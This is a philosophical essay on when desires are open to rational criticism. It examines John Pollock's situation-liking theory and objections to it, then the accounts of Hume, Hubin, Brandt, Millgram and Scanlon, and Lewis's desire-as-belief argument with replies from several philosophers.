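The standard for detecting this error is situation-liking, or how much the agent likes its present situation as a whole. Pollock calls it the "court of last appeal". The traveller's desire is mistaken if she wouldn't like travelling, and her liking for travel is mistaken if travelling doesn't make her like her situation more.

Pollock stops there because he thinks situation-liking, unlike feature-liking, has no particular object to be wrong about. He argues that the object can't be the whole history of the world, past and future, because that history never changes. A man having a tooth filled likes his situation less than he will tomorrow, though he may believe the same things about the world's history on both days. The object can't be the world at a single instant either, because the things that matter to people take time, and their feelings depend partly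 on what they expect to happen next. Pollock concludes that situation-liking is a feeling of satisfaction that rises and falls and, like some kinds of gloom, isn't about anything.

Pollock describes situation-liking as a mixture of all the positive feelings people have, and doesn't identify it with happiness or enjoyment. He says it may only be possible to define it precisely by its role, as the state people rely on when they evaluate goals and plans. This makes the theory hard to refute, because if a critic finds people relying on something else, that might be another ingredient of situation-liking. But Pollock also claims that people can detect the state by introspection, though not infallibly. Someone who gave up a goal purely because she believed it was wrong, and felt no better or worse for doing so, would therefore be a counterexample.

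An agent could instead base its desires on its beliefs about what is objectively good. Pollock rejects this because he thinks nobody has plausibly explained how an agent could find out what is objectively good.

### Working out what a feature is worth

How someone feels at one moment is a poor guide to what she should want, because an unpleasant hour at the dentist may prevent months of toothache. Pollock therefore treats situation-liking as the rate at which a life produces value, and adds it up over time. Let *L*(*t*) be the agent's situation-liking at time *t*. The value that a feature *F* causes on one occasion is

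∫ [*L*(*t*) with *F* − *L*(*t*) without *F*] d*t*,

and the value of *F* is the expected value of this quantity, given that *F* occurs. When he evaluates a whole course of action, Pollock continues the sum to the end of the agent's life. He sees no reason to give later feelings less weight than earlier ones, except that the agent may not live to have them.

The agent only needs to consider what *F* would change. Suppose Joan is hungry and thinks about making a sandwich. She considers the slight effort of going to the kitchen and making it, the pleasure of eating it, and the relief from hunger. She ignores everything else because she assumes the sandwich won't affect how much she likes the rest of the world.

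The traveller's case shows how new information can change the sign of a value. Suppose her trip lasts two weeks and that its effects simply add up:

| Part of the trip | Days | Change per day she expects | Change per day she finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sights | 10 | +3 | +3 |
| Food | 14 | +1 | −2 |
| Flights | 2 | not considered | −6 |
| Jet lag | 4 | not considered | −3 |

She expects the trip to be worth 30 + 14 = 44, but it turns out to be worth 30 − 28 − 12 − 12 = −22. With these numbers, neither mistake alone would have made the trip a bad idea. It would have been worth 20 if she had only overlooked the flights and jet lag, and 2 if she had only been wrong about the food.

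She can't tell from one bad trip whether she should stop wanting to travel, because the value of travel is an average over the ways a trip might go. Suppose she thinks a proportion *p* of future trips would be worth 44 and the rest −22. Travel is then worth 44*p* − 22(1 − *p*), or 66*p* − 22. This is positive if *p* is more than a third, so she should keep the desire if she expects more than one trip in three to go as she imagined.

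People rarely do such sums. Pollock suggests that they imagine the ways a plan might turn out, notice how much they like or dislike each one, and have a fast module "mush them all together" with a rough sense of how likely each is. The traveller presumably did something like this before she left but didn't imagine the flights. Omissions like this can make the method go badly wrong.

### Learning what one likes

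Pollock gradually gave experience a larger role. Hitchcock reports that in 1995 Pollock speculated that people acquire feature-likings by imagining a kind of situation and responding to it, because they often have to act before they have enough experience to reason about what they like. In *Evaluative Cognition* (2001), feature-likings became the entries in the agent's database of values. Each entry recorded how much the agent had learned to expect a feature to change its situation-liking. In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), Pollock renamed situation-liking "state liking" and gave a chapter to "evaluative induction". In his review of the book, the philosopher Adam Morton describes evaluative induction as a way for a person to work out which features of her environment tend to cause states she likes.

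Morton expects the method to work better in some environments than in others, and asks whether it suits the ones people normally live in. It should work well for food, which a person can try often and judge at once. It should work much less well for careers, because few people try more than two or three and the effects take years to appear. Pollock's best reply is that people can learn how they feel about small features and add up the results. Someone who has learned from short trips how she feels about flying, strange food and foreign languages can use that to estimate the value of a year abroad.

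Morton also worries that people make mistakes when following procedures. Pollock wants procedures that use little memory and computing power, but Morton suspects that these tend to be harder to follow accurately. He distinguishes a procedure that would solve our problems if we followed it from one we would benefit from *trying* to follow, and thinks that Pollock mostly describes the first kind. Pollock could reply that his agent holds its values only provisionally, so later experience can correct a mistake. This reply is good in the case of the traveller who comes home disappointed, but weak in the case of the one who travels for years without noticing that she hates it.

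Long-term goals are the hardest to correct. In the 2006 theory, an agent judges each small plan by what it adds to a "master plan", which Morton describes as a slowly evolving and very incomplete plan of life. The agent keeps this plan while it works well enough, and does most of its careful thinking about the smaller ones. Morton notes that this allows "a finely-calculated voyage" to disaster. The unhappy traveller could choose every flight and hotel with great care and never ask whether she should be travelling at all. Morton accepts that any compromise between planning the details and planning the whole would have some version of this problem, but complains that Pollock hasn't justified this particular compromise. Pollock could reply that the agent will switch to a better master plan if it finds one, but that doesn't explain what would prompt it to look, so the complaint seems fair.

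### Liking a situation because of a mistake

How much a person likes her situation depends on what she believes about it, and those beliefs may be false. Pollock discusses the experience machine, described by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1974, which can make the world seem any way a person chooses without her knowing she is inside it. Pollock imagines wanting to construct a unified field theory of physics, which is beyond his ability. The machine could make him believe he had done it, and he would be very content. He thinks this gives him no reason to enter, because he wants to construct the theory, not merely to believe he has.

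He therefore has the agent ask how much it would like its situation if it had true beliefs about all its relevant aspects. In 1995 he called this the situation's "objective likability". The agent uses its actual liking as a default measure of value, and corrects that measure when it discovers that a false or missing belief affected how it felt. A more complete correction overrides a less complete one.

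Suppose Joan is enjoying a walk by the sea and her situation-liking is 8. She has forgotten that she promised to collect her niece from a party, and if she remembered, her situation-liking would fall to 2. But her brother has already collected the child, and if she knew this as well, it would rise to 7. Correcting for the promise alone would put the value of her situation at 2, but correcting for both facts puts it at 7.

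This correction handles the experience machine well, but it has trouble with surprises. Joan would enjoy a thriller less if she already knew who the murderer was. Her ignorance is a missing true belief that affects how much she likes the film, so the correction seems to require, absurdly, that she value the film as if someone had told her the ending. Pollock could say that not knowing the ending is part of the situation she is evaluating, so the correction should leave it in place. But he would then need a way to distinguish this harmless ignorance from the kind the machine produces, and "relevant" is too vague for that.

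### Desires that survive the verdict

Pollock's example of a desire that reasoning fails to remove is a dish full of garlic. Its smell can make a person long to eat it even though she knows that it won't taste as good as she imagines and that the indigestion will make her regret it. (Pollock uses such cases against theories that judge a desire by whether it would survive full information, since a compulsion might.)

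Hitchcock objected that a rational agent could keep a desire like this and override it, as a thirsty person does when rationing water. The best reply is that thirst, unlike the desire for the garlic dish, is worth keeping. Drinking is usually good for the thirsty person and bad only at this moment, so she benefits from still wanting to drink later. If garlic always makes the diner ill, her desire for it is useless to her. Resisting it takes effort, and since Pollock's agents act on their strongest present desire, she may eat the dish anyway.

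Pollock could therefore restrict this half of his rule to goals that are bad in general, and let the agent override desires whose goals are only badly timed. The agent would still need to override some desires it ought to lose, because people can't delete a craving at will. Someone who ought to lose her desire for garlic has to resist it in the meantime.

In *Irrationality and Cognition* (2008), Pollock traces practical irrationality to a general difficulty in overriding the mind's built-in shortcuts. When he presented the paper at a conference in 2004, he gave a narrower explanation, conditioned feature-likings, according to an abstract in his list of publications. The later version seems better, because it also covers hunger and pain, which don't depend on conditioning. In both versions, the irrational person may have judged the goal correctly, but the judgement fails to control the desire.

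The 2004 abstract adds that people who notice a violation of rationality tend to want to correct it. This tendency would help an observer distinguish someone who has Pollock's rule but breaks it from someone who doesn't have it. A diner who craves the garlic and wishes she didn't probably has the rule, while a diner who sees nothing odd in wanting a meal she expects to regret may not.

### Desires that never arrive

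Pollock illustrates the other half of the rule with his own experience. He knew he always enjoyed skiing, but knowing this didn't make him want to go. He thought it should have, and called the failure a sign of irrationality. Another philosopher, Tom Christiano, pointed out to him that people sometimes get around this problem by using a different desire. If a friend suggests a ski trip, Pollock may agree because he doesn't want to disappoint the friend, and he will then enjoy the skiing.

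His explanation of irrationality doesn't fit this case very well, because there is no craving to override. Instead, he lacks a way to get from a favourable judgement to a desire.

Pollock was also less clearly irrational than he suggests. He knew that he enjoyed skiing *when he went*. If he went only in good snow, with friends, when he was well rested, he could infer little from those days about how much he would enjoy skiing alone on a wet day. The formula for the value of a feature has the same problem if the agent estimates that value from past occasions, which may have been unusually favourable. In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock argues that decisions should use causal probabilities, which concern what an action would bring about. An agent that estimated these correctly would avoid the mistake, but to do so it would need to know more than that it had always enjoyed the activity before.

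This half of the rule might also require too many desires. Joan could probably name a hundred things she would enjoy this afternoon. If she had to desire them all, she would again have to compare a huge number of options, which is what goals were supposed to prevent. Pollock can reply that the rule applies only when an agent concludes that a goal is suitable, and a limited agent will consider few goals in one afternoon.

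How many desires remain depends on what "suitable" means. If positive value is enough, as in *Evaluative Cognition*, Joan should want both to see the sea and to visit her brother, even if she would enjoy the visit much more. Hitchcock reports a stricter test from the 1995 book, which allows criticism of a desire whose goal has a low expected value relative to the alternatives. Joan's desire to see the sea fails that test. The looser test seems better here, since she will need another goal if her brother cancels.

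### Whether everything comes down to pleasure

Pollock admits that his theory closely resembles that of Jeremy Bentham, who held that happiness is the only thing with intrinsic value, but he says he is explaining how people evaluate things, not what is really valuable. This doesn't satisfy the philosopher Timothy Schroeder in *Desire and Pleasure in John Pollock's Thinking about Acting* (2010). He thinks Pollock elegantly shows that desires are more fundamental than preferences. But he objects that Pollock relies on psychological hedonism, roughly the view that pleasure and displeasure are what ultimately motivate people, without convincingly answering the philosophical and empirical objections to it. Pollock was at least aware of the question, since one section of his book is titled "Is State Liking the only Value?"

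Hitchcock's paper contains a partial defence of Pollock's view. Situation-liking is much broader than the food, warmth and other bodily comforts that the word "pleasure" suggests. John Stuart Mill said he would rather be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied pig, and Pollock's agent can agree, because it may like the life of Socrates more. The correction for false beliefs also separates Pollock from the simplest hedonists, who would have to recommend the experience machine.

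More recent work also gives Pollock some support. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers (2025) argues that pleasure and displeasure have a "near-ubiquitous" role in decision making, which the usual explanations of action fail to recognise. He also thinks desires that involve feeling are quite distinct from goals, which fits Pollock's view that an agent can have a goal without liking what it leads to. Brain studies have also found some separation between wanting and liking. Even so, pleasure could play a part in nearly every decision without being the final standard for any of them.

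Depression is a harder problem. In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder argued against pleasure-based theories of desire on the grounds that depression can greatly reduce a person's pleasure without reducing their lasting preferences and affections as much. Pollock can explain why a depressed father still wants his daughter to be healthy, since desires and feature-likings are separate from the father's current feelings and can outlast a change in them. Pollock can also say that the father will care about her health again when he recovers, and that the sum over his life includes the years after his recovery.

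But suppose the father will never recover, and his daughter's health will make no further difference to how he feels. The formula then gives her health no value for him, so by Pollock's rule he should stop wanting it, which seems clearly wrong. The correction for false beliefs doesn't help, because the father may know everything relevant about his daughter. Situation-liking is a good test for many desires, such as the desire to travel, but Schroeder seems right that Pollock needed a better defence for using it to test all desires.

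### Other people

Hitchcock's remaining objections are that Pollock's agent is solipsistic, unsocial and egoistic. It is solipsistic because Pollock gives it no way to talk with other agents. This matters for goal revision, since a friend who has heard the traveller complain in six countries may realise before she does that she hates travelling. The best reply is that Pollock's theory of belief already allows for testimony. Hitchcock himself describes how Pollock treats the agreement of two witnesses as a reason to believe what they say. An agent that could understand speech could use the friend's remark as evidence about itself. It would still lack the discussion in which the traveller gives her reasons and her friend challenges them.

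The agent is unsocial because it can't belong to a group that makes decisions together. If Joan is the treasurer of a club that has voted to mend its roof, she can't cancel the goal just because she has stopped enjoying the fundraising. Pollock could treat membership as something Joan values, and the club's decisions as facts she must plan around. This would work while she likes belonging to the club, but it doesn't explain why she might still owe the other members her help once she no longer does. Hitchcock presents this gap, like the other two, as something missing from the model, so someone could perhaps fill it without giving up the rest.

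An agent that is "egoistic" in Hitchcock's sense can still care about more than its own comfort. Most parents like their situation more when their baby is healthy, apart from any inconvenience to themselves, and Pollock's agent can be like them. He also suggests that people may have built-in responses to moral aspects of their circumstances. But if a parent doesn't care whether the baby is ill, this isn't a mistake under the theory, and Hitchcock concludes that, morally speaking, Pollock's rational agent "is a monster". Pollock could reply that such a parent is wicked but not irrational. Many philosophers would accept that distinction, but it means that Pollock's rule covers only some of people's reasons for changing their goals.

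The reply is less effective when the parent does care. Suppose the baby has an incurable illness, and a pill would permanently stop the parent from minding. Pollock's formula adds up the feelings the parent would have after taking the pill, so it favours the pill. Unlike someone in the experience machine, the parent would have no false beliefs to correct. Yet a loving parent who imagined looking at the sick child and feeling nothing would probably be horrified. Pollock himself says that people evaluate a situation by imagining it and noticing their response. He could make the formula fit this description by measuring future situations by the likes and dislikes the agent is disposed to have now. The traveller's desire would still be a mistake, because she was already disposed to dislike the food before she tasted it.

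## Other philosophical accounts of when a desire is open to reason

Pollock judged a desire by whether the agent would like what it leads to. Other philosophers use different tests, and some think a desire is open to criticism only when something is wrong with the beliefs behind it.

Nadia has wanted to be a barrister since she was fourteen. After a year of training with barristers, she knows she would dislike the career. She would spend most days alone with documents, and she hates the hostility of the courtroom. She has no false beliefs about any of this, but she still wants to be a barrister.

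### Mistaken beliefs

Hume thought a passion could be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person acting on it chooses means that won't achieve her end. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, gives the example of wanting to wear a garlic necklace because one believes in vampires. Even in such cases, Hume thought that, strictly speaking, the judgement was unreasonable and not the passion.

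Hume argued that only something that represents the world can conflict with the truth. The belief that it is raining represents the weather, so it can be false. He thought that a passion represents nothing. Someone who is angry is simply in a certain state, just as she is when she is thirsty or more than five feet tall.

Hume would not call Nadia's desire unreasonable, because it meets neither of his conditions. But if she had wanted the career only because she expected to enjoy it, her desire should have disappeared during her training, like Hume's longing for the bad fruit. It persisted, so Hume would have to say that it now has some other basis or none.

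Hubin calls a desire basic if no other desire currently motivates it, whatever originally caused it. He imagines someone who has so often turned on a tap to get a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for no further reason. Nadia's ambition may likewise have begun as a way to enjoy herself and become basic over the years.

Hume could also explain why Nadia feels torn. He thought that some passions, such as a general desire for what is good, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. Suppose a calm passion favours another career and a violent one favours the law. Hume would say that Nadia shows strength of mind if the calm passion wins and lacks it if the violent one wins, but that even then she is not being unreasonable.

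Hubin thinks Hume is roughly right that desires are beyond criticism, but that his argument for this fails. A gambler may care only about winning money and know that each roulette spin is independent of the last. If he still bets as though red were "due", his action is irrational, although all his beliefs are true. Actions, like desires, don't represent the world, so the fact that desires represent nothing can't by itself show that they are beyond criticism.

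### Desires that get in the way

Hubin defends a neo-Humean view that allows people to criticise a basic desire for its effects. Nadia also wants free evenings and peace of mind, and her longing for the law may lead her to give up both, which is a reason to try to get rid of the longing. But Hubin thinks that while she has the longing, it gives her some reason to become a barrister, though her other desires may outweigh that reason.

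In practice this will often lead to the same choice as Pollock's rule, under which she should lose the desire. The two views differ when nothing else is at stake. Suppose Nadia must choose between law and accountancy, and would dislike them equally. On Hubin's view her longing can break the tie, whereas on Pollock's the longing is a mistake. Hubin's view seems more sensible here, since she would lose nothing by taking the job she has always wanted.

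A case invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit makes the neo-Humean view less appealing. A man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than mild pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit says the man's preference is irrational because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

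Hubin replies that nobody can give a further reason for a basic desire. The man in Parfit's example can't justify his indifference to what happens to him on Tuesdays any more than the rest of us can justify our concern about it, except by appealing to other things we want. To show that the man is irrational, Parfit would need a standard that every rational person must accept, and Hubin doesn't think he has provided one.

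However, the man's own attitude when Tuesday comes does provide a standard, and Nadia's later dislike of her job could play the same role. Hubin could ask why someone should be guided now by an attitude she will have only later. Neither side can win this disagreement by pointing out a false belief. But it seems very odd to say that knowing she will hate something gives a person no reason to avoid it.

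### Repeated exposure to the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt gave facts a larger role in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He had noticed that many psychotherapists changed their patients' behavior partly by confronting them with facts, and from their methods he developed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly pictures the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise.

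Brandt's test of whether a desire is rational excluded anything that might introduce someone else's values. Nadia could picture a long Thursday with 400 pages of bank statements each time she felt the longing. But her father couldn't tell her that she was wasting her talents, and nobody could reward her for changing her mind or relax her artificially before she began. If her longing faded after a few months of this, Brandt would call it irrational.

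The test usefully separates knowing a fact from having it in mind. Nadia may know how lonely the work is but think only of closing speeches when she imagines her future. Her desire might survive that knowledge because she rarely thinks of both at once.

A desire might also survive months of vivid reminders of the relevant facts. Brandt accepted that some desires resist extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that his definition makes these desires rational. Sennett thinks that counting them as rational is a serious mistake. By Brandt's definition, a man who can't stop drinking after losing his job, his family and his friends would have a rational desire to drink if no amount of reflection removed it, and someone so severely psychotic that facts had no effect on her would have no irrational desires.

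Sennett suggests dividing desires into three groups instead of two. Irrational desires are those that facts would remove or alter, rational desires are those that facts would create or strengthen, and desires that facts would not affect are neither. Under this scheme, Nadia's longing would no longer count as rational just because facts don't change it. But the scheme still gives no grounds for criticizing her longing or the drinker's craving.

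Brandt's test can also condemn desires that seem fine. Hubin imagines someone who would like tripe for dinner but would lose his appetite if he repeatedly pictured where tripe comes from. This only shows that he is squeamish, and he has as much reason as before to eat the tripe. Nadia might enjoy criminal law and yet lose all interest in it after picturing the photographs of injuries too often. Hubin concludes that the important question is whether a desire *should* survive the facts, not whether it *would*.

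Brandt did offer people reasons to care about the result. He argued that most of us prefer to have rational desires, because we are uncomfortable when our desires conflict with what we know, and that irrational desires tend to make us less happy. But he admitted that these reasons don't apply to someone who is uninterested in happiness or in avoiding this discomfort. Hubin points out that the reasons therefore depend on what the person already wants, as a neo-Humean would expect.

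*Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes two readings of Brandt's test. On the first, surviving the test makes a desire rational, whatever the cause of its survival, so the drinker's craving counts as rational. On the second, a desire survives because it is already rational, and the test detects this. The second reading could exclude the craving as a false positive, but Brandt would then need to say what the test detects, and he had hoped to replace talk of what is good with talk of what survives.

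The same work objects that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation. Picturing the bank statements may weaken Nadia's longing simply by linking it with boredom, much as a smell can put someone off a food. She may end up healthier without having reasoned about anything. This objection seems right about some cases, but the two processes are hard to separate, because a person who deliberates about a career also pictures it and notices how she feels.

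### Wanting with full information

Brandt tests a desire by considering what a process would do to it. Many philosophers have instead preferred informed-desire theories, which hold that what has value is what a person would desire if she were fully informed about everything relevant. Pollock traces these theories to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick and says that most desire theories in ethics follow him.

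These theories handle ordinary mistakes well. Suppose someone wants to drink from a glass because she doesn't know it contains petrol. She would not want to if she knew, so drinking from it has no value for her. The theories also allow for goals a person has never considered. If a fully informed Nadia would love to restore old boats, then restoring them has value for her even if the idea has never occurred to her.

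Pollock objects that a compulsion, like the craving for garlic, can survive full information. A person may be irresistibly drawn to someone while knowing she will regret the affair. What she should desire can therefore differ from what she would desire if she knew everything.

If Nadia's longing is like this, an informed-desire theory gives the wrong answer. Defenders can reply that she is not fully informed, because she knows only about the law. If she knew just as well what it was like to be a teacher, an engineer and a boat restorer, she might want one of these more. This reply helps with the choice of career but not with the compulsion, because a desire can persist alongside a stronger one.

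A better reply is to ask what a fully informed Nadia would want the actual Nadia to want, rather than what she would want for herself. An informed drinker might crave a drink and still hope that his less informed self would lose the craving. This test classifies many compulsions correctly. But it judges one desire by another, which could also be compulsive. A woman obsessed with thinness might know all the facts and still want her actual self to share the obsession. Defenders would have to explain why that desire doesn't count, and they couldn't say that she lacks information.

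### Learning what matters

In the theories discussed so far, facts act on desires from outside, by correcting a belief or causing a change. The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that people can reason their way to new concerns. In one of his examples, Michelle revives a tree and learns that doing so is pleasurable because it is a challenge. Millgram thinks this is very like ordinary induction, in which a person who has seen many swans draws a conclusion about swans in general. In practical induction, the general conclusion is about what is worth pursuing.

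Nadia has had about 200 working days to do the same. If nearly all of them were miserable and she still sees the career as worth pursuing, she is like someone who has waited for 200 late buses and still expects the next one to be on time. Millgram can therefore criticise a desire that persists despite the facts, because he treats failing to learn from them as a failure of reasoning.

It also gives Nadia a reason to check whether her experience is representative. Trainees may get the dullest documents, and her supervisor may have been unusually unpleasant, so a year of bad days is much better evidence about being a trainee than about being a barrister at forty.

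Michelle's second conclusion, about *why* she enjoyed herself, is more useful. Suppose Nadia had five good days, and on each she had to explain something complicated to people who knew nothing about it. She could conclude that she likes explaining things, which would give her a reason to consider teaching. Practical induction can thus supply a new goal as well as count against an old one.

A neo-Humean can describe this differently. Hubin discusses a woman who discovers that skydiving would give her pleasure. He says she had a reason to skydive all along, because she already wanted pleasure and skydiving was a means to it. In the same way, Michelle may have wanted pleasure from the start and only learned how to get it.

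Part of Millgram's answer is that pleasure isn't any particular sensation. Elation may come with light-headedness on one occasion, butterflies in the stomach on another, and nothing noticeable on a third. So there is no single feeling that Michelle wanted all along and that the tree happened to produce. This makes the neo-Humean description less natural but doesn't refute it, because people can want things that involve no particular sensation, such as success, and then learn how to get them.

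Millgram also attacks the assumption behind that description. Shemmer (2020), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, identifies Millgram's target as the claim that desires give reasons without support from any other fact. Millgram compares desires with beliefs. If Nadia could make herself believe at will that a bus was outside, that belief would be a poor reason to run for the door. Likewise, if she could make herself want a saucer of mud at will, it is hard to see why she should dig one up. Hubin would disagree, because he thinks someone who simply wants a saucer of mud has a reason to get one, even if the rest of us can't understand her.

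Pollock cites practical induction as the kind of reasoning his own agent uses to learn what to value. But the agent's conclusions must ultimately agree with how much it likes its overall situation. If pleasure is as varied as Millgram says, Nadia may find it hard to tell whether a week was good or bad, and may even be too absorbed in something to notice she is enjoying it.

### Judgements about reasons

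T. M. Scanlon gives beliefs even more authority over desires. He objects that informed-desire theories leave out the word "should". As The New York Review of Books puts his point, reasons concern how people should be motivated, which is a different kind of truth from how they are or would be motivated. Adding that people *should* pursue what they would want if informed doesn't answer the objection, because that claim already uses the idea of a reason and so can't explain what a reason is.

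According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon holds that the desires that motivate people are judgements about what they have reason to do. He also describes a second kind of desire, in which a person keeps thinking of something in a favourable light and noticing apparent reasons for it. Nadia may judge that she lacks a good reason to become a barrister and still find herself picturing the jury's faces as she sits down after a brilliant speech. The speech seems to her to be a reason to pursue the career, but she judges it to be a very weak one, so her attention is at fault. She can recognise this without imagining months of psychotherapy.

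Scanlon's account also allows for reasons that have nothing to do with Nadia's enjoyment. Suppose poor defendants in her town badly need lawyers. She could judge this a good reason to practise law, even though she would dislike every day of it. On Pollock's theory, it is hard to count their need as a reason unless helping them, or failing to, affected how much she liked her situation. On Scanlon's, she can keep the goal and treat her dislike of the work as a drawback.

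The difficulty is that Scanlon takes the idea of a reason as basic and doesn't explain it in other terms. If Nadia judges that the wig and gown are an excellent reason to spend forty years in a job she hates, her desire matches her judgement. Most people would criticise the judgement itself. Scanlon can say that it is false, but he gives her no procedure for finding this out, whereas Brandt and Millgram both do.

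Scanlon's account also fits some desires better than others. Hawkins, in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between motivated and unmotivated desires. People have motivated desires because they recognise reasons for them, as when Nadia wants to read a contract because her client needs advice. Unmotivated desires are ones people simply find themselves having. Hawkins thinks these are closer to what people ordinarily mean by "desire" and are generally not sensitive to reasons in the way other attitudes are.

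A longing that began at fourteen may well be unmotivated, and it may no more follow Nadia's judgement than thirst would. But she might be reluctant to dismiss it as something that merely happens to her. Scanlon has asked what makes a desire fully a person's own, meaning part of who she is. An ambition that has shaped half of her life fits that description much better than thirst does, even if she never reasoned her way to it.

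### Desire as a belief about the good

The most radical proposal is that desiring something is the same as believing it to be good. If this were true, any reasoning that changed the belief would also change the desire. In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), David Lewis introduces the idea with a dispute over a job. A philosophy department must choose between Neiss, an old friend of yours and a delightful colleague, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe hiring him would be good, and this belief seems to have moved you against all your desires.

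Lewis sides with Hume. He says that some desires are warm, like the wish to have Neiss down the corridor, and others are cold, like the desire to hire the best candidate, but that both kinds can move people. He then argues that a precise version of the anti-Humean view contradicts the standard theory of how a rational agent changes its mind.

Let C(*X*) be the agent's confidence that *X* is true, from 0 to 1, and let V(*A*) be how strongly she desires *A*, on the same scale. Let *A*° be the proposition that *A* is good. The desire-as-belief thesis is that, for every *A*,

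V(*A*) = C(*A*°).

This must remain true as she learns new things. Let V′ and C′ be her desires and confidence after she learns that *A* is true. Lewis assumes that learning this doesn't change how desirable she finds *A*, so V′(*A*) = V(*A*). She also updates by conditional probability, so that C′(*A*°) = C(*A*° given *A*). Putting these together,

C(*A*° given *A*) = C′(*A*°) = V′(*A*) = V(*A*) = C(*A*°).

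So her confidence that *A* is good can never depend on whether *A* is true. That is far too strict, because ordinary evidence can easily link the two. Let *A* be the proposition that Nadia becomes a barrister, and suppose she starts with these probabilities:

| | It would be good | It would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| She becomes a barrister | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| She does not | 0.3 | 0.2 |

At first there is no problem, because her confidence that it would be good is 0.6 both overall and given that she becomes a barrister (0.3 out of 0.5). Then a mentor she trusts completely tells her that she won't both become a barrister and find that it was good. This removes the top left entry, and the remaining 0.7 becomes her new total. Her confidence that it would be good is now 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, but given that she becomes a barrister it is 0. If she then learns that she will become one, her desire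 must drop from 0.43 to 0 under the thesis, but must stay the same under Lewis's assumption.

V measures how good it would be for *A* to be true, averaged over the different ways it could be true. As Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief*, the weights in this average are the probabilities of those ways given *A*. Learning *A* doesn't change these weights, so it shouldn't change the average either, provided that the value of each fully specified possibility is fixed. The assumption can therefore hold even though people often lose interest in things once they have them.

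Replacing the equation with near-equality or proportionality doesn't help, because the gap between the two sides can be large and go in either direction. But Lewis's result is less damaging to Pollock's rule, which relies on a goal's expected value rather than the agent's confidence that the goal is good.

### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, trace the trouble to evidence that mixes facts with values, like the mentor's remark. They divide each possible world into two parts, all the ordinary facts and all the facts about what is good. If the agent treats the two parts as independent, then learning ordinary facts never changes her beliefs about value, and the thesis no longer conflicts with Lewis's assumption.

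Bradley and List think the assumption loses its appeal if she doesn't treat them as independent. They imagine judging athletes by a decathlon. An athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres will hope the high jump counts for more. If she learns that she will do well in the 100 metres, she may hope the opposite. Her evaluations have changed because of what she learned, and nothing seems wrong with that.

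The reply shows that the thesis is not always contradictory, but it is less helpful for a goal like Nadia's. Whether a career is good depends on ordinary facts, such as its hours, as well as on values, so the proposition "a career in law would be good" doesn't belong wholly to the second part of the pair. Bradley and List regard the thesis as most defensible when limited to completely specific descriptions of the facts, and nobody plans in that much detail. Independence would also prevent Nadia from learning what is good from how her year of training went, and Millgram thinks people do learn this way.

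Hájek and Pettit reject a different part of the argument, Lewis's assumption that *A*° is the same proposition for everyone at all times. They suggest that what "good" refers to may depend on the agent's state of mind. If "a career in law is good" means roughly "I approve of a career in law", its meaning can change when Nadia's attitudes change, and the proof no longer works.

Lewis anticipated this move and thought it too easy, because one can nearly always find some proposition whose probability matches the strength of a desire. The move also makes disagreement hard to explain. If Nadia's father says that the law is a good career and she says it isn't, each would only be reporting an attitude, and both could be right. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they have similar minds can treat such a difference as a sign that someone formed an attitude badly. This explains why Nadia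 and her father would keep discussing the question. But if her belief that the career is good is only a belief about her own approval, she can hardly use it to find out whether she ought to approve.

Their proposal works better for "right" than for "good". Suppose the right option for Nadia is the one that would produce the most good on average, given her own probabilities. Her belief that law is the right choice can then change when she learns about the hours, and she can still be wrong about what is good.

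Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues for a simpler solution, that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness rather than her confidence that it is good. Suppose one career has a 90 per cent chance of being slightly good, worth 1, and another has a 50 per cent chance of being wonderful, worth 10, and both are otherwise worth nothing. Desire-as-belief implies that Nadia should prefer the first, by 0.9 to 0.5, whereas Broome's account implies that she should prefer the second, by 5 to 0.9, which is surely more sensible. Broome says that both Hume's followers and their opponents should accept this version, and that it is consistent with decision theory.

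Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, support a connection between desire and belief about what is good. They argue that Lewis's assumption conflicts with the decision theory he was using. Even without the assumption, they refute every version of desire-as-belief that recognises only two levels of goodness. Versions that link desire to expected goodness at many levels can be consistent, as long as the content of propositions about value isn't fixed.

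Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, prove a stronger form of Lewis's result but suggest three ways to avoid it. One is to adopt a version of causal decision theory, which judges actions by what they cause. Another is to deny that decision theory can express the anti-Humean view. The third is to say that the result applies only to extremely idealised agents. The third is natural for agents with limited resources, who don't have a precise probability for every proposition and couldn't update them all if they did. It avoids the contradiction, but it also gives up the precise standard.

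### When something bad still looks good

Temptation is a problem for desire-as-belief even without the mathematics. Hawkins discusses an example from the philosopher Gary Watson, in which an exhausted mother is bathing a baby who won't stop crying and for a moment wants to drown it. She doesn't believe this would be good in any way, and the thought disturbs her. She is resisting a temptation, but if her desire were a belief that drowning the baby would be good, she would be contradicting herself. The same goes for Nadia, who would believe both that the career is good for her and that it isn't.

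The philosophers Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie suggest instead that to desire something is for it to *appear* good to you. A straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and a career in law may likewise look good to Nadia even if she believes it isn't. Since an appearance is not a belief, Lewis's proof doesn't apply to it. Hawkins sees some truth in this view but objects that it still seems to require the concept of goodness, which a toddler who wants a chocolate bar may not have.

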